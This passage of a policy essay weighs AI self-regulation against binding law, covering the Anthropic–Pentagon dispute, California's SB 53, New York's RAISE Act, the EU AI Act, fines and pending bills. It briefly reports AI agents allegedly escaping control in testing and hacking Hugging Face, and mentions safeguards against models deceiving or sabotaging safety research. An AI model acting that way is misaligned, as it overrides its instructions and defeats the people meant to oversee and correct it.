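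This is a good argument for waiting if bad laws are hard to repair, and a weak one otherwise. Say that a good law prevents 10 units of harm a year, while a bad one does 4 units of net damage. A law written today has a 50% chance of being good, and one written in two years' time has an 80% chance. (All these figures are invented.)

| Choice | Expected benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Legislate now and never revise the law | 30 |
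| Wait two years, then legislate | 58 |
| Legislate now and replace the law after two years | 64 |

Waiting does much better than a permanent law but slightly worse than a law that legislators revise. Legislatures often don't revisit a subject for many years, so the first row is realistic. An expiry date would force them to revisit it. They could also specify only the result that a developer must achieve and let an agency update the technical details.

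The comparison leaves out the chance of a disaster during the two years of waiting, and counting it would favour acting now. It also leaves out companies' own mistakes. Companies can correct a bad rule faster than a legislature can, but they can drop a good one just as fast, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Small firms and foreign rivals

Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, and one with $100 million loses 10%. The effects of the EU's 2018 privacy law suggest that this burden matters in practice. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect, and that the market for these suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues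 concluded that the same law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. Losing some of those apps may have been justified, but the law also seems to have discouraged people from creating new ones.

A law could avoid most of this by covering only frontier developers, which already spend billions of dollars on their models. That would work quite well against the use of AI to find new software flaws, but not against scams or fake personas, because a small company's model is good enough for those. Legislators therefore can't fully protect small developers and also stop every kind of misuse.

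Strict rules might also drive development abroad, though the best-known European cases are milder. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU because it found the rules there unpredictable, but it did not move a laboratory. Moving would not help a developer avoid a law that applies to everyone who sells in a country, wherever they train their models. It could help a developer avoid a limit on training itself.

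How much rules on AI developers would reduce the American lead over China depends on whether they slow training. If a rule holds each finished model back for two weeks of testing, but the developer can train the next one in the meantime, the tenth model is delayed by two weeks, not 20. Rules that slow training would reduce the lead more and could also send customers to Chinese open-weight models.

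### Courts, insurers and customers

Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI, and people can already sue a company that harms them. Thierer's approach relies heavily on such law. Frontier developers are also now rich enough to pay enormous damages. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking new funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but most of that value consists of profits investors expect in future, and much of it would vanish after a disaster, when the victims needed the money. US courts are also often reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a customer's deliberate crime. Ball's plan would protect certified developers from many of these lawsuits, so it would make the public safer only if certification prevented more misuse than the threat of being sued does.

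Investors could demand caution too. Basu reported that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such a warning helps protect the company if shareholders sue but does nothing for anyone else. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", so he apparently doesn't expect shareholders to make those decisions easier.

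An insurer has a better reason to inspect a developer, because the insurer pays for the damage. The nuclear operators' insurer takes their inspection grades into account for this reason. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Insurers would have no reason to reduce the risks they exclude. The government could make insurance compulsory, but that would require a law.

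Companies that want to show they can regulate themselves can also make their promises enforceable by contract. Clark and Hadfield describe how clothing retailers responded to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh. American retailers such as Gap formed an alliance that wrote safety standards into their contracts with suppliers and inspected factories. European retailers such as H&M went further and let outside arbitrators enforce their commitments. Their governing board included trade unions, and an official from a United Nations agency chaired it. The six companies that signed the 2026 accord could adopt a similar contract without waiting for Congress. They would have to specify who could bring a claim, and competition lawyers would have to check the penalties.

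### Who pays to shape the rules

Critics of AI laws often predict that the largest companies will write them to disadvantage their rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does stand to gain if a law requires testing and reporting that it already does, because its rivals will bear most of the new cost. That is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but a rule can benefit both the company that proposes it and the public.

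Election spending suggests that the industry has put more money into preventing rules than into writing strict ones. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the accord. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up separate groups for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

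A company's lobbying doesn't always match its public statements. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk.

Capture is therefore a real problem, but it is a poor argument for self-regulation, in which companies openly write their own rules. Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord that now binds Meta. When large companies lobby a legislature, it at least has to vote in public, and the companies' rivals and critics can lobby it too.

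### When the government wants the dangerous use

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department better supports the case against government control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side contests. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the department already permitted offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

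Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether Claude could be used for these purposes.

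On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Congress had created the supply chain power to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had called the company hostile in his memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

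Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She struck down one designation and, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

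On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

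On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

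The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and can't change or shut down a model the department is already running. The majority in Washington thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work, and noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Both can be true, since Anthropic has no access to the current model but decides how to train the next one. The department tests each new model before using it. Those tests would probably reveal a crude restriction but might miss a subtle one.

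### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a technology the armed forces depend on. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception, which would be unworkable in the middle of a battle.

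But Anthropic couldn't stop the department from doing anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier, Hegseth said it had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. A company has little power over a customer that can easily go elsewhere. It would have much more if no rival could match its model, as was briefly true of Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency reportedly began using that model in April, during the dispute.

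For the same reason, a company's refusal is weak protection against a government that wants to misuse AI. If five companies could supply a surveillance system and each was 70% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 17%. Anthropic's refusal did bring the issue to the public's attention and made officials defend their position in court. But if Congress banned the uses that Anthropic feared, the ban would bind every supplier and the department as well.

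The dispute also shows what officials might do with a general power to license AI models. With that power, they could have threatened to withdraw Anthropic's licence, which would have hurt it far more than losing military contracts. This may be why some people who usually favour light regulation took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the libertarian Cato Institute, four technology trade associations and Ball among Anthropic's supporters in court. Michael is now building the system through which AI companies are to report breaches and jailbreaks to the government. Companies that have seen how he treated Anthropic may be reluctant to report frankly.

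However, the government did all this without an AI licensing law, using powers that Congress had written for other purposes. In June it also ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took that order as further evidence that the country needs a regulatory system with "a more stable equilibrium". A statute could require officials to publish their reasons, hear the company before acting and let it appeal. Those safeguards aren't certain to work, as the two conflicting rulings show, but self-regulation doesn't provide them.

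### Making attacks less harmful

Another reason to expect less of developers is that society could make attacks less harmful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat aligning models as only one of the many defences they favour, and say that resilience "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. For banks and elections, resilience would mean measures such as tested backups, faster repairs and paper ballots.

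Good defences reduce the amount of harm that developers can prevent. If attacks would cause 100 units of harm and developers' safeguards stop a fifth of them, the safeguards prevent 20 units. If better defences halve the damage from each attack, the same safeguards prevent 10.

This does not make Kapoor and colleagues defenders of self-regulation. They want serious institutional reform, and they criticise both people who treat existing rules and professions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and governments regulate electricity heavily.

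Resilience may also need binding rules. Banks, for example, will probably spend too little on backups unless a regulator makes them spend more. Relying on resilience would move some duties from AI companies to banks, software makers and public agencies, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

### Objections to one law and to every law

Most of the arguments against regulation are strongest against a particular kind of law.

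| Objection | Where it is strongest | How a law could reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know too little | Detailed technical instructions | Set the result and make developers share what they know |
| Rules go out of date | Fixed numbers in a statute | Add an expiry date or let an agency update them |
| Small firms can't afford to comply | The same duties for everyone | Cover only the most capable models |
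| Development moves abroad | Limits on training at home | Cover everyone who sells in the country |
| Large companies write the rules | Licences that keep newcomers out | Publish lobbying contacts and open the standards to rivals |
| Officials abuse their power | Broad discretion to punish | Require reasons, a hearing and a right of appeal |

Someone who wants no law at all has to argue that legislators won't adopt these remedies, or that even with them the law would do more harm than self-regulation. Those are reasonable fears about a government that treated a contract dispute as a threat to national security, but they are much less convincing as claims about every government. They also have to be weighed against what companies do when nobody can compel them.

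The remedies also have drawbacks. An expiry date, for example, lets legislators replace a bad law, but it also gives the largest companies a regular chance to weaken a good one.

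## Comparing self-regulation with binding law

California and the EU already have laws for frontier developers, so these fears can be checked against a short record. A law can add five things to a company's promise: a duty to publish, a duty to report incidents to an authority, inspection, a penalty, and a power to stop a release. The 2026 accord includes only a form of inspection, an audit by a firm the company chooses.

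| Law | Duty to publish | Duty to report serious incidents | Inspection | Maximum fine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
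| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Promptly, or within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as President Biden's executive order. Its strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company decides what goes into its framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, as saying it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

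Clark and Hadfield call this approach management-based regulation. The company assesses its own risks and writes a plan, and the government punishes the company if it has no plan or breaks the one it wrote. Officials don't need to know how to test a model, which partly answers the objection that they know too little. But a company that can be fined for breaking its plan has a reason to write a vague one. Under SB 53, it can also weaken the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

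The law also covers misuse quite narrowly. It applies to catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank and approves each step, however much damage he does. It also doesn't cover ordinary fraud, fake personas or political persuasion.

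New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill, sponsored by Alex Bores, the legislator whom Leading the Future later targeted. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and cut the fines. The law still improves on California's because its 72-hour deadline is shorter in most cases and an office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers.

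State laws can also face legal challenges. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reported that Colorado replaced its AI law with a much narrower one in May, after federal litigation. A judge had already barred the state from enforcing the law against alleged violations while xAI sought an injunction. Colorado's law deals with automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, so the case is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge, but it shows how a developer can delay enforcement.

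### The complaints against OpenAI

The first known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. OpenAI had rated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

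The state attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law, and there is no sign that a fine or formal finding followed. An ambiguous framework is a good defence against this kind of law, because a prosecutor first has to prove what the company promised.

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, looks harder to dismiss. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on its next three major releases, which included GPT-6 Astra, so 12 ratings were missing. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the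 older framework doesn't cover loss of control, and since April 2025 it hasn't covered political persuasion.

This gap was found without a leak or an inspection. A duty to publish makes some breaches almost certain to come to light, but an official still has to act on them. OpenAI would owe up to $12 million if a court counted each missing rating as a violation, or up to $3 million if it counted each model.

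OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It might have sincerely changed its mind, or it might want to burden its rivals.

### Europe's law and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

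In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in courts and schools. These now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The delay matters less for misuse than it may seem to, because fraudsters would not have registered their chatbots as high-risk systems anyway. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nudes, and the European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026 (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). That was 11 months after the Grok scandal, much slower than the two weeks xAI took to restrict its chatbot, but the ban covers every such app and doesn't rely on bad publicity to make a company act.

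The Act says little about how a developer should meet its duties, so a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including the developers. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

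This is co-regulation, and the part that industry helped write is stronger on misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little in the Act itself addresses malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures to prevent it. The code has also had an effect outside Europe. The four dangers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the code requires developers to assess. Once OpenAI had published the framework to comply with SB 53, California could enforce its commitments on all four, including manipulation, which OpenAI had earlier dropped.

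Codes like this fail when the companies that help write them push for requirements they already meet. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the safety measures in a draft of the code already had precedents at several companies, so the code probably asks little that is new of the best companies and mainly affects the laggards. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that the code leaves developers too much discretion, that enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments lack the expertise to check complex AI agents.

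There is almost no enforcement to judge yet. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which is the strongest power in any of the three laws, but officials will find it hard to use against a model that thousands of European businesses rely on.

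### What the fines are worth

A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty is more than the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $30 billion, roughly the annual rate Anthropic reported in April 2026 (the leading companies probably earn more now). It can follow a safety rule by delaying a model for two months, or break the rule and release on time. Its revenue over two months is $5 billion, but the delay would cost it less than that because customers can keep using the old model.

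| Chance of paying the maximum fine | Expected fine in California, one violation | Expected fine in the EU | Largest loss, as a share of two months' revenue, that the EU fine outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $90 million | 1.8% |
| 50% | $500,000 | $450 million | 9% |
| 90% | $900,000 | $810 million | 16% |

If waiting would cost the developer 10% of its sales over the two months, it would lose $500 million. The EU's maximum fine of $900 million outweighs that loss only if the developer thinks it has at least a 56% chance of paying it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the developer makes in sales in about 18 minutes. Matching the loss would take 500 violations, each certain to be fined.

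The EU column also overstates the penalty for a fast-growing company, because the limit is 3% of the *previous* year's turnover. If revenue has tripled in a year, the maximum penalty is $300 million, and the developer in the example would gain by breaking the rule even if it were sure to be caught.

I would not conclude from this that SB 53 is useless.

The law mostly requires companies to write things down, and it never orders a delay. The writing might take a few staff a few weeks, so a 50% chance of a $1 million fine is probably enough to make companies comply. That penalty is too weak when keeping a promise is expensive.

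The law may deter developers more than this arithmetic suggests, because a developer that waits saves on computing as well as losing revenue, and a formal finding that it broke the law could frighten customers and help people who sue. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Daily fines would deter slightly more. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for evading federal testing, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Two months of defiance would then cost at least $60 million, still far less than $500 million.

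### The bill the Senate blocked

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that went well beyond publication. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main parts:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
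- Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Early access could help against misuse even if the board never stopped a release. If the board's tests showed that a model was unusually good at finding flaws in banking software, the government would have up to 45 days to warn banks and software makers. The release might be delayed by much less than 45 days, since developers could finish their own tests in the same period. An earlier Warner bill gave the National Security Agency 21 days' access but no power to require approval or repairs, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

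Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily during a race with China.

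Cruz's worry about authority is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a bill that didn't yet have a number was a poor candidate for passing without debate. But these are reasons to amend the bill, and the talks that might have led to changes had stalled by the day of Warner's attempt, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

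One objection is almost no evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill. Hawley, for example, also wants mandatory testing before release. Cruz said he was still working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Older laws

Officials and private lawyers are already acting without new statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the Hugging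 Face attack.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September and sued the company seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it tested models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest both accusations in court, but no safety framework or voluntary report had given the public that number.

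The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Consumer law of this kind can give a voluntary commitment some legal force, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. The penalties can also be large. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, or $2.5 billion if each of a hypothetical million misled customers did. However, companies may respond by promising less.

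The suit also shows the limits of a subpoena. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). An inspector with a right to enter and look, like the ones at a nuclear plant, would depend less on what the company chose to send.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Private plaintiffs are suing too. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) covers cases brought on behalf of teenagers and adults allegedly harmed by chatbots, including some who died. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball's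 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Most of these cases concern a model that hurt its own user or acted against instructions. Older law is weakest on misuse, because courts are reluctant to blame a manufacturer for a customer's crime. Criminal law does apply to the person who misuses the model. Duball quotes President Trump as promising to have the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA "nab" bad actors. Prosecution may work against a fraudster in the United States, but it did little about the Russian and Chinese operators whom OpenAI and Anthropic caught, because they were in countries that don't hand over their own agents.

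### Private regulators under public control

A bill in Congress is fairly close to Clark and Hadfield's plan for licensed private regulators. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes "independent verification organizations", licensed by a federal centre for AI standards, that would audit frontier developers. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would pay $1 million per violation. That sum is again too small to deter a company that expects to lose far more by admitting the hazard.

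Whether private regulators stay strict depends on what they would lose by going soft. Say a licence is worth $100 million in future profits, and leniency would bring in another $5 million a year in fees. If leniency carries a 20% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $20 million, and it pays to be strict. If the government hardly ever checks and the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $2 million, and it pays to be lenient. (The figures are invented.)

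The government also has to be willing to take away a private regulator's licence. With about six frontier developers as customers, there might be room for only two or three regulators, and closing one would leave developers with almost no choice of regulator. Accounting has this problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four very large firms remained, and in 2005 US prosecutors chose not to indict one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared destroying it. Clark and Hadfield find a more encouraging example in British legal services, where approved bodies regulate lawyers under a public overseer. But these bodies regulate many thousands of lawyers, so no single lawyer matters much to them.

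Politicians could also corrupt the scheme. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal AI centre, which has since been renamed, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be independent. A White House that controlled the licensing could protect a friendly developer or threaten an unfriendly one through its auditor. Fixed terms for the centre's leaders and a right of appeal to a court would make such interference harder.

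### Models that domestic law can't reach

A country can regulate foreign developers that want to sell there. The EU can fine a Chinese company with European customers or order it out of the market. It cannot enforce either penalty against a company with no customers or property in Europe.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate by law. A law can require a developer to test a model before publishing the weights, and it can order websites in its territory to stop hosting them, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A law is therefore most useful before publication, and only the developer's own government can be sure of controlling publication. For the strongest open-weight models, that is usually the Chinese government.

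This is the main reason to want an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could in principle reach the developers that American and European laws don't cover. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and a state that broke this one would face no fine. It would start as a voluntary commitment between governments, which would face the same temptation to go fast while others are careful. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may ask other countries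 for rules that it hasn't yet put into its own law.
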